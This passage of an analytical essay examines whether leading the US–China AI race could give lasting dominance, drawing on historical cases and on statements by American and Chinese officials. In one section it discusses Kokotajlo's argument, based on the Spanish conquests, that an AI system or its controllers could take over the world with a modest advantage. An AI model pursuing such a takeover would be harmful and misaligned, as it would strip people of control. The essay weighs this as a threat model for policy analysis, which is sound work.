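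Roosevelt's decision to start the Manhattan Project was sensible given what he knew, since being second to Hitler could have been disastrous. The failure to reconsider it in 1944 is the more worrying precedent. If the United States began a crash programme because it thought China was racing to superintelligence, and then learned that China was not, there would probably be other reasons by then to continue the programme. China might also have started racing in response, as the Soviet Union did in August 1945.

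### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later, but the shock of Sputnik lasted much longer. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

Sputnik was frightening mainly because the rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. In December 1957 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably have 500 operational intercontinental missiles by 1962 at the latest. Critics of the Eisenhower administration warned of a "missile gap", and Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies lowered their estimate of the current Soviet force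 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about half a dozen at most, fewer than America had.

The mistake had several causes. Analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed the government would want that many. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, favoured high estimates.

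Kennedy's government soon learned that the gap did not exist but still expanded the American force, which reached 1,054 intercontinental missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union, alarmed by this expansion and by its retreat over Cuba, built even more, and by 1972 it was well ahead in numbers. The false belief in a gap had helped to cause the Soviet buildup. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller makes the same point about AI, arguing that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, even if they are wrong.

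Estimates of AI progress could go wrong in similar ways. An analyst can count a country's chips and power stations but cannot tell from them whether its government intends to build superintelligence. Companies attract customers and investors by exaggerating what their models can do, and laboratories that want government support benefit from exaggerating what the rival country's models can do. Analysts eventually used satellite images to correct the error about missiles, because launch sites are large and look different from factories, but a data centre for dangerous AI can look the same as one for harmless AI.

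Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, objects that comparing AI to the space race encourages people to look for a finish line. Reaching orbit and landing on the Moon were clear milestones, whereas AI develops continuously and affects nearly every industry. This is a good objection to calling any particular model a victory. It is less persuasive against people who expect an intelligence explosion, because their finish line is the point after which the leader progresses too fast for others to follow. No stage of the space race sped up the leader's progress in this way; the Moon landing, for example, did not make the next American rocket easier to build than the next Soviet one.

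### British industry and the Opium Wars

China has its own reason to fear falling behind. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, Britain used steamships and better guns to defeat China, a much larger country. Britain took Hong Kong, opened five ports to its merchants and demanded 21 million silver dollars. In a second war, from 1856 to 1860, British and French troops occupied Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. Chinese schoolchildren learn that these defeats began a "century of humiliation" and that backward countries get beaten.

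This case supports the claim that an industrial lead can let one country impose its will on another, even on the far side of the world. But Britain did not try to govern China, because it wanted trade and occupying the country would have been ruinously expensive. Britain did come to govern India, but the East India Company began conquering it in 1757, before steam power mattered, and relied heavily on Indian soldiers and on divisions among Indian rulers.

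Britain's lead was also temporary. Germany and the United States adopted and improved on British methods, and by about 1900 each made more steel than Britain. The British advantage over China lasted longer, but Britain gave up its special legal rights there in 1943 and returned Hong Kong in 1997.

Defeat changed Chinese values enormously without replacing them with British ones. Reformers blamed the old order for China's weakness, and the government abolished the Confucian civil service examinations in 1905. The dynasty fell in 1912, and the revolutionaries who won in 1949 were Marxists. A country that loses a technological competition may therefore abandon its own values to catch up. A Chinese official could fear this even if no American planned to rule China.

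### What a few hundred Spaniards did

In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the Spanish conquests to argue that an AI system or the group controlling it might take over the world with only a modest advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Both men had far fewer resources than the empires they attacked.

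The obvious objection is that disease helped the Spanish. Smallpox killed a huge number of Aztecs during the war, and had already helped start a civil war among the Incas. Kokotajlo replied with the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515. His small fleet took control of much of the trade in the Indian Ocean, where diseases gave the Portuguese no such advantage.

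Local allies are harder to explain away. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés, and without them he would almost certainly have lost. Kokotajlo can answer that a clever AI could also exploit its opponents' divisions, which would make takeover easier. But the Tlaxcalans had never met people like the Spanish and could not know what would follow, whereas governments have been reading warnings about superintelligence for years. Albuquerque's conquests were ports and sea routes. Portugal never governed most of the people around the Indian Ocean, and the Dutch took many of its positions in the following century.

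The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca states are the closest historical match to permanent defeat. Neither state ever returned, and epidemics and forced labour killed most of their people within about a century. Spain abolished their state religions, and most of their descendants became Catholic. But parts of the old cultures survived, and millions of people still speak Quechua, the main language of the Inca empire, and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs.

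Spain lost Mexico and Peru in the 1820s, but its language and religion remained. A winner's values can long outlive its power. This makes the argument about AI more worrying in one way, since even a temporary lead might have permanent effects. But Spain did not get what a government racing for permanent control would want, because the people who inherited its values used them to build independent states.

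### Who gained from electricity and machine tools

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises in the world's economic ranking by spreading general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries, more widely than its rivals do. The more familiar explanation is that a country rises by dominating the newest and most profitable industries.

The best test is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain. Germany led the world in chemicals and made most synthetic dyes, so it should have done best if new industries had decided the result. Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead instead because American firms used machine tools in a much wider range of industries, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could install and adapt them. A century later, Japan led in memory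 chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It never did, partly because computing spread faster through the rest of the American economy, according to Ding.

Electricity spread too slowly to explain America's initial rise. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, nearly two decades after Edison opened a power station in New York. Their share reached about half only around 1920. Having the invention early brought little benefit until owners redesigned their factories, replacing one large engine and its shafts and belts with many separate motors.

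If AI follows this pattern, reaching AGI a few months late will matter little. Chinese leaders' comparisons of AI with steam and electricity fit this view. But Ding's cases show which countries became richer, not whether they could conquer or silence others. American productivity has exceeded Britain's for more than a century, yet Britain has remained an independent democracy, although the two countries were friendly for most of that time.

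AGI could also weaken the mechanism behind these results. Electricity spread slowly because people had to learn how to use it and redesign factories around it. AGI could do this kind of engineering itself. People would still have to build machines, change laws and give up old habits, so adoption would probably be much faster than before but not immediate.

### Confucianism and the First Emperor

None of these leaders tried to make their values permanent, but Chinese emperors did. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill cites the emperors to argue that one set of values can win out over many others and then persist for a very long time.

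Before 221 BC, China was a collection of warring states, and philosophers of many schools competed for their rulers' attention. The state of Qin conquered the others and governed by the principles of Legalism, which favoured strict laws and harsh punishments over Confucian virtue. Its ruler called himself the First Emperor and announced that his successors would be the Second, the Third and so on for ten thousand generations. In 213 BC his government ordered people to burn Confucian classics and other books. He died three years later. Rebellions broke out, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC, 15 years after it began.

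The First Emperor of China had unmatched military power but could not secure his succession. Officials hid his death and forged an order so that a weak younger son would inherit. The emperor's laws were also so severe that, according to the traditional account, conscripts who were late for duty rebelled because they expected to be executed anyway. An emperor with loyal AI officials and soldiers would have avoided both problems.

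The next dynasty, the Han, was more successful. Emperor Wu, who reigned from 141 to 87 BC, gave official posts to scholars of the Confucian classics and founded an academy to train future officials. Later dynasties chose officials through examinations on these texts. With interruptions, Confucianism remained the state's official teaching for about 2,000 years, and even the Mongol and Manchu conquerors of China adopted it.

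Confucianism rose more slowly than this account suggests. The historian Liang Cai found that only a small minority of Emperor Wu's highest officials were Confucians, and that they became powerful only after a purge near the end of his reign had destroyed many established families. If so, Confucianism's victory depended on luck, which supports MacAskill's view that a different philosophy might have won.

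It is less clear that the values themselves stayed the same. Han governments kept much of the Legalist system of laws and officials. Buddhism and Daoism spread widely after the dynasty fell, and in the twelfth century the philosopher Zhu Xi reinterpreted the Confucian classics partly in response. His interpretation became the basis of the examinations. Rulers preserved the texts much better than their meaning. An AI that could answer questions as the founders would have might remove that weakness.

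Confucianism also lasted without a permanent winner. Dynasties rose and fell, and each found the same body of trained officials useful. Governing through these officials resembles training AI systems on a country's constitution and giving them the work of government. The system survived two millennia of rebellions and conquests, but it ended in 1905 because competition with stronger foreign states had convinced China's rulers that they could not keep it.

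### Which links the cases support

History strongly supports the claim that a technological lead can sometimes let one power rule others, but the losers were usually far behind, divided, or both. When the rival was large, united and only a few years behind, the leader gained influence but not control. The United States, for example, did not gain control over the Soviet Union during its four-year atomic monopoly. For the four-month American lead on Epoch AI's index to be an equal advantage, research would have to run 12 times faster than in the 1940s.

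No case supports the claim that dominance becomes permanent. Followers copied the leader, subjects rebelled, or the leader decided that control was not worth maintaining. The evidence on values is more mixed, because Catholicism in Mexico and Confucianism in China both survived the governments that imposed them. Coming second was intolerable for the Aztecs, but not for the Soviet Union in 1949 or Britain in 1900.

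AI could differ from all these cases because past conquerors needed people. Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, Britain needed Indian soldiers, and the First Emperor needed conscripts and honest courtiers. These people could demand a share of the gains, change sides or teach the conqueror's methods to others. A state whose AI did all the work of such people would not face those limits on its power. It could also watch for rival projects far more closely than the United States could watch the Soviet Union in 1949, when radioactive dust in the air was the only way Washington learned of the first Soviet nuclear test.

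The failures of past conquerors are therefore evidence mainly about the years before such AI exists, when a government still depends on human engineers, soldiers and allies. In that period a lead is likely to erode, as earlier ones did. Past errors about rivals are also evidence about that period, because Roosevelt in 1941 and Kennedy in 1960 were judging programmes they could not see.

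## What American leaders say, and who persuaded them

American leaders of both parties say the United States must win the AI race, but few explain what winning would mean or how long a victory would last. As a result, it is often unclear whether they think losing would be permanent or simply want their country to stay ahead.

Some statements are better evidence of what leaders think than others. A slogan mostly shows what a politician expects an audience to like. Officials word a strategy document more carefully because departments will later cite it when asking for money, but the drafters may settle on a vague phrase that everyone can accept. Officials have less reason to pose in private, but the public then depends on a reporter's account. Former officials can write more frankly, but they know how things turned out and may remember their reasons as better than they were.

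An official who speaks of "dominance" may mean a lead that is valuable, decisive or irreversible, so the word alone does not show that the official thinks a loss would be permanent.

### The Biden administration

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commissioners wanted more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. A government might take all these measures for any important technology.

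Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Paul Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, thinks the speech prepared the way for the controls on chip exports to China that followed in October. Sullivan's list of technologies also included quantum information systems, which hardly anyone expects to give one country permanent control of the world.

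Transformer attributes the chip controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. This is doubtful for the original controls, because Transformer also says that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after those controls. Three ideas then became popular in Washington policy circles: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever got there first would seize lasting dominance. Together, these ideas are very close to the full argument for racing, and they could well have influenced the later, stricter controls. But Transformer does not quote any official making the claim about lasting dominance.

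The best-known private account comes from the administration's last week. On 13 January 2025 a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest threat to national security. He named the speed at which AI would transform the world, rather than the obvious answers, China and Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). A few days later, in the interview behind Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed.

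The Axios reporters added that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China, and that the officials had "basically said" nothing else mattered. Amadori and colleagues attribute this statement to Sullivan, but it is the reporters' summary of what several unnamed officials told them. It is good evidence that these officials cared intensely about staying ahead, but weaker evidence that they had a permanent advantage in mind, because an official could care just as much about an advantage that would last ten years.

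Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, gave Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* an interview in March 2025, headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites the interview in an account of the race to AGI. Buchanan thought AGI would bring great economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and that the United States had to lead. Later that year he and Tantum Collins wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American dominance in AI could erode or even end. They evidently thought the existing lead was insecure, but that view is compatible with expecting AGI to make a later lead permanent.

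Sullivan's other remarks also fit poorly with a race for everything. In *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, an interview republished by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called for "managed competition", in which the two countries "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to prevent a conflict. He thought this could survive even the arrival of very powerful AI. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he pointed to Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He argued that neither country should race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers. He would have less reason to plan for a long, managed rivalry if he expected one side to subdue the other for good.

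The strongest official wording of the period came from outside the administration. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a new Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The commissioners wanted the government to fund private companies through long contracts instead of building the technology itself, but they still described AGI as something that someone would reach first. Their recommendation was not government policy, however, and they did not have to find the money or negotiate with China afterwards.

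### The Trump administration

On his first day back in office, Donald Trump rescinded a Biden order that, according to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden had held American companies back without asking whether China would do the same. Soon afterwards, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the administration meant to maintain American dominance in AI.

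In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Colin Kahl, in Foreign Affairs, reads the plan as treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor, and its title, *Winning the Race*, supports that reading. But the plan's second sentence predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem, meaning its companies, chips, models and customers, will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country could later lose that position. In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump called on the country to "achieve and maintain" its dominance, which also implies that the lead could be lost.

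Sacks was more specific, saying that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that standard the United States could win without building AGI, and could later lose if its customers switched to Chinese suppliers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was not trying to reach AGI before China, because he did not expect it soon. He called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The progress of 2026 has made that judgement look premature, but it is still good evidence about the beliefs behind the policy.

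Trump's remarks are harder to interpret. In September 2026, while dismissing warnings of an AI catastrophe, he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Bolt (2026) put in a headline in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*. The slogan implies that AI will settle the wider contest between countries, but doesn't indicate how or for how long. Trump also insisted that America was leading China and would stay ahead.

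A week later, Trump predicted that AI would be bigger than the internet, as Bolt (2026) reported in *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet*. The internet made American companies rich without putting China under American control, so his comparison doesn't imply that AI would do so. The next day he rejected "globalist" control of AI and promised to keep racing to become the undisputed leader, according to Datoc (2026) in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*.

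According to Bolt, Trump's statement comparing AI with the internet supported both innovation and accountability, so he did not reject all oversight. But a promise of undisputed leadership leaves unclear what would happen to a country that came second.

### Eight possible futures

The most careful treatment of permanence by anyone who has held high office is an essay that Sullivan wrote after leaving government. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published by *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman refuse to bet on one prediction. They argue that every confident AI policy depends on hidden assumptions about three questions:

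- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", with impressive but uneven abilities that stop improving for a time?
- Will rivals find breakthroughs easy to copy, or hard?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on using and imitating what others invent?

Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds, and a policy that suits one may be foolish in another. If superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing, the United States might need a second Manhattan Project, with strict secrecy and the tightest export controls it can enforce. If superintelligence is possible and China is racing, but breakthroughs are easy to copy, a secret national project would achieve little, since China would soon have whatever it produced. The government should then put much more effort into protecting its computer networks, its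 infrastructure and the public's health from AI-enabled attacks. If AI is bounded, the rivalry becomes a long contest in innovation and manufacturing, with lower stakes.

Sullivan and Feldman think even a narrow lead could prove decisive if AI progresses to superintelligence, but they are more cautious about whether it would last. They mention the argument that a self-improving system could make catching up effectively impossible, but treat this as the extreme case of "hard to catch up" rather than their starting assumption. They write that even if the United States reached superintelligence alone, its position might not be permanent, because China would probably start racing overnight.

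The three questions are not independent, as acknowledged in the essay. If they were, and each answer were equally likely, the scenario that calls for a Manhattan Project would have a one-in-eight chance. But whether China races will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how easily it expects to catch up. American policy can also affect the answers, since export controls may make catching up harder and a crash programme may persuade China to race.

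This is how Sullivan reasoned in 2026, a year after leaving office as national security adviser, and it does not show how he reasoned in 2022. It does make it less likely that he had ever regarded permanent dominance as settled fact. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) again describes a long contest. He compares it to the space race and to the rivalry between the Athenian and Spartan navies, and says that the countries that prevail are those that adapt.

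### Valuable, decisive or irreversible

The table gives the strongest claim that each statement's words support.

| Statement | Kind of evidence | Claim about leading in AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Official advice | Valuable |
| Sullivan on the largest possible lead, 2022 | Public speech | Valuable |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Official advice | Decisive |
| Biden officials to Axios, 2025 | Private account | Decisive |
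| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Official strategy | Valuable |
| Sacks on the American technology stack | Public remark | Valuable |
| Trump's slogan, 2026 | Public remark | Decisive |
| Sullivan and Feldman, 2026 | Later essay | Irreversible, as an extreme case |

Some of these are judgement calls. Trump's slogan could mean only that AI is very important, and the officials who spoke to Axios may have believed more than Axios reported. But only Sullivan and Feldman discuss irreversibility explicitly, and they do not assume it. The claim that a belief in irreversibility guided American policy comes mainly from its critics. Triolo, for example, writes that officials in both parties' administrations have sought to slow China because they believe reaching AGI first brings a decisive strategic advantage. He also describes the advantages they feared China would gain as "unspecified", which suggests that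 many of them had never worked out what would follow.

Studies of public language find a similar pattern. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies a theme of "AI nationalism" in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. It defines this as the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. A comparison of national narratives about AI, summarised by the British International Studies Association, finds that Americans present leadership in AI as a way to keep their global leadership and military superiority. People can hold both beliefs without expecting a final victory.

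Officials' public statements are a poor measure of what they believe, though. Researchers could use a confidential survey to ask officials how long a 12-month lead would last, whether the loser could recover, and what risk of catastrophe they would accept to avoid coming second. A war game could show whether officials playing the US government slow down when they learn that their AI is unsafe and China is close behind. Transformer's account relies instead on documents, public remarks and comments from outside experts. These sources can show that an idea was popular in Washington, but not how many officials held it or how firmly.

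Officials who support racing may do so for different reasons. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, makes this point in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length. Some people want to win a race to AGI because they expect it to bring a lasting advantage over every other country. Others think that is a fantasy but still want to lead in an important technology during a tense rivalry. Both groups can vote for the same data centres and military budget. They would disagree only over a choice that makes sense on one view and not the other, such as accepting a high risk of losing control in order to be first.

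Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks this confusion is itself dangerous. He asks whether mutual assured destruction would have worked if decision-makers had had very different ideas of how destructive nuclear weapons were.

### How the idea reached Washington

Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage reached Washington partly through people who were worried about AI catastrophes. According to Triolo, the policy of restricting chips originated with researchers interested in AI safety, some of them connected to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The most advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips that only a few companies can make, so controlling the chips looked like a practical way to keep dangerous systems from anyone who might misuse them. Triolo says that in 2021 and 2022 this general concern about misuse shifted to China.

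Several people then took these ideas into government. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute and worked at the National Security Commission on AI. Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, came to the Biden White House from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. According to *WIRED*, cited by Transformer, these three were among several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office and did the main work on the chip controls.

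Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. It funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had earlier given OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who counted lock-in as a weak point in his own argument about this century, joined Anthropic in 2025.

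Technology companies were warning about China before most officials had heard of AGI. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators questioning him about a privacy scandal that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

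Defence contractors had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that put new technology into its armed forces fastest would win. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive also argued that either America or its adversaries would "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI war". Later that year he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that a bid to monopolise superintelligence would provoke sabotage.

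Companies have also used China to argue against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead. In its advice to the White House on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic also referred to China's progress, and Google wrote that policy would decide the outcome of a global competition. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

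Most of this lobbying does not depend on the claim that a loss to China would be permanent. A company that wants a military contract or fewer rules only has to persuade officials that China is close behind and that losing the lead would be damaging. The AI Now Institute argues that presenting economic and security goals as a single arms race has already won American AI firms their government's patronage, whether or not the race has an end.

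Permanence matters more to the case for denying China chips, because that policy requires American companies to give up large sales now to prevent a much greater loss later. The industry is divided over it. Anthropic wants tighter controls and describes them as the way to win. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls them "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

The people who gained influence under Trump had different connections. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta and Amazon, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Vance had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support his Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. These connections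 may help explain why the administration began to define winning as selling American technology everywhere, which benefits the companies that sell it.

Some executives did claim that a lead would be permanent, but they were talking about companies, not countries. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would afterwards be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Investors might like the idea of a company that can't be beaten. So far, though, rivals have stayed only months behind the leaders.

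### Interest and sincerity

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the fullest academic account of this lobbying, and the Transformer article draws on it. It argues that technology companies used the story of a race with China to win military partnerships, lighter regulation and, in some cases, export controls. In a paper of his own, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

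The word "fiction" in Ó hÉigeartaigh's title refers to the claim that China is running this race. He does think AI could plausibly reach a point where the leading country can keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into global dominance. If he is right on both counts, a race would be dangerous to start, and the United States might be starting one.

Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles are one example. But Rendall and colleagues think some advocates probably believe what they say, and Transformer grants that some have legitimate concerns.

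Belief and interest are often impossible to separate. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if governments and companies race. But anyone who sincerely believed his argument would have made the same investments, so they are evidence of sincerity as well as of a conflict of interest. Triolo points out that in 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei may have changed his mind because his company benefits, or because he came to think the race would happen anyway.

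Someone with a financial stake in AI can still be right about it. Readers can check Aschenbrenner's reasoning about submarines and missile defence without knowing what he owns. Motives matter much more when listeners have to take someone's word, as American officials did when Altman told them about a secret Chinese programme. A company's report of a rival's hidden plans therefore deserves more suspicion than its argument about what superintelligence could do.

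The critics have interests too. Nvidia can sell more chips if officials stop seeing AGI as a finish line. Triolo has consulted for companies on China and technology. Amadori and colleagues work for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and for Conjecture, an AI company.

Transformer's article criticises the influence of Coefficient Giving, and Transformer discloses that the foundation is its main funder and also supports the centre where the article's author works. If that money dictated conclusions, Transformer would probably not have published the article. RAND, which also took money from the foundation, has published both Sytsma's model of a runaway economic lead and the doubts of Fearon and Mazarr. The funding is better evidence of which questions received attention in Washington than of how people answered them.

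A slogan can do harm even when its author does not mean it literally. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

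## What Chinese and other leaders say

Chinese officials often write about AI, but mostly about using it in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. They mention AGI much less, and none of the main national plans contains the claim that the first country to build it could dominate the rest forever. Analysts disagree on how much this reveals about what China's leaders think.

### The national plans

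In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese leaders also spoke of gaining a "first-mover advantage". *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) connects this phrase with state-backed research on modelling human thought. The phrase doesn't show that Chinese leaders expected a permanent advantage, because a first-mover advantage can be temporary.

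Some of the research in the plan was nevertheless ambitious. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* covers about 30 organisations working on conventional AI, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, three fields the plan names. It concludes that China sees this work as moving towards general AI.

Later plans focus more on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched the AI+ Initiative to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its best-known targets, which China could meet without improving its best model, are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

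The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. Red Flag Manuscript's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in a party magazine, quotes a passage on using China's plentiful data, complete range of industries and many possible applications to extend AI+ and achieve a "revolutionary leap" in productivity. In the first essay, Yang Jianlei calls AI a general-purpose technology whose ultimate role is to be a new tool of production. As well as this focus on use, he wants China to lead in invention instead of following other countries.

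China's planning commission, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI with steam power, electricity and the internet, as has *A vision for AI development* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. Each of these technologies made some countries much richer and stronger than others, but no country kept any of them to itself for long.

Xi Jinping has spoken about AI at study sessions of the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior leaders. In October 2018 he told them that developing AI quickly was an important way to win the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he called for self-reliance in chips and basic software, and for AI development strongly focused on applications. He also warned of unprecedented risks. State media publish only summaries of these sessions, so outsiders learn what the party wants officials to hear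 but little about what the leaders said to one another.

### Translating "general"

In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), encourage innovation and guard against risks. The term can mean "general-purpose AI" as well as "artificial general intelligence", the usual English translation, which makes the statement sound like OpenAI's mission. The Politburo may have meant systems like ChatGPT, which was general-purpose but well short of AGI and had come out five months earlier.

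A few weeks after the Politburo meeting, the city of Beijing used the same term in the title of a policy. The policy covered computing power, training data, large models and uses in fields such as government and medicine. Beijing would need all of these whether it wanted AGI or only its own ChatGPT. Some Chinese scientists, however, clearly mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense, including those at the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Always translating the term as "AGI" will therefore exaggerate official ambitions, but always using "general-purpose AI" may conceal them.

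Superintelligence has a different name in Chinese. Peng and Zeng (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a dialogue in the party newspaper People's Daily, separate it from general AI, which Peng describes people discussing with enthusiasm. Several other phrases are also easy to misread in English:

| Chinese phrase | Literal meaning | What an English reader may take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| *tongyong rengong zhineng* | General-purpose artificial intelligence | AGI |
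| *yingde zhudong* | To gain the initiative | To win the race |
| *yingzhe tongchi* | The winner eats everything | Whoever is first rules the rest |
| *zhineng baofa* | An outburst of intelligence | An intelligence explosion |

### What counts as winning

Chinese officials usually describe winning as having the initiative, which means being able to set the terms of competition. A country without it is "passive" and has to react to others. For example, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), published on Qiushi's website, argues that only a country that masters the key technologies, coordinates its industries and finds more applications can gain the initiative. A country can later lose the initiative, so the phrase suggests a lead that is valuable but reversible.

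A People's Daily article of August 2026 comes closer to the American argument. Chen and Li (2026) write in *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* that AI development increasingly has a "winner takes all" character. They argue that an ecosystem has a strong lock-in effect once it has formed, and that a country that is one step slow may end up on the defensive. Both are researchers at a provincial centre for the study of Xi's thought, so they probably did not stray far from acceptable opinion.

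But the lock-in Chen and Li describe is commercial. Once developers and customers have built their work around one country's chips, software and models, switching is expensive. David Sacks defines winning in a very similar way, as the world running on American technology instead of China's. Chen and Li don't predict that the slower country will be permanently subject to the faster one, and they recommend, among other things, financial support for the industry and trial schemes for new regulation.

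In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng also sees adoption as a way to get ahead. He contrasts China's pragmatic AI+ path with an American bet on reaching AGI first. In his view, China's open models will attract foreign developers and poorer countries, much as Mao's forces took the countryside before surrounding the cities. A government following this strategy could try hard to lead the world in AI without caring much who reaches AGI first.

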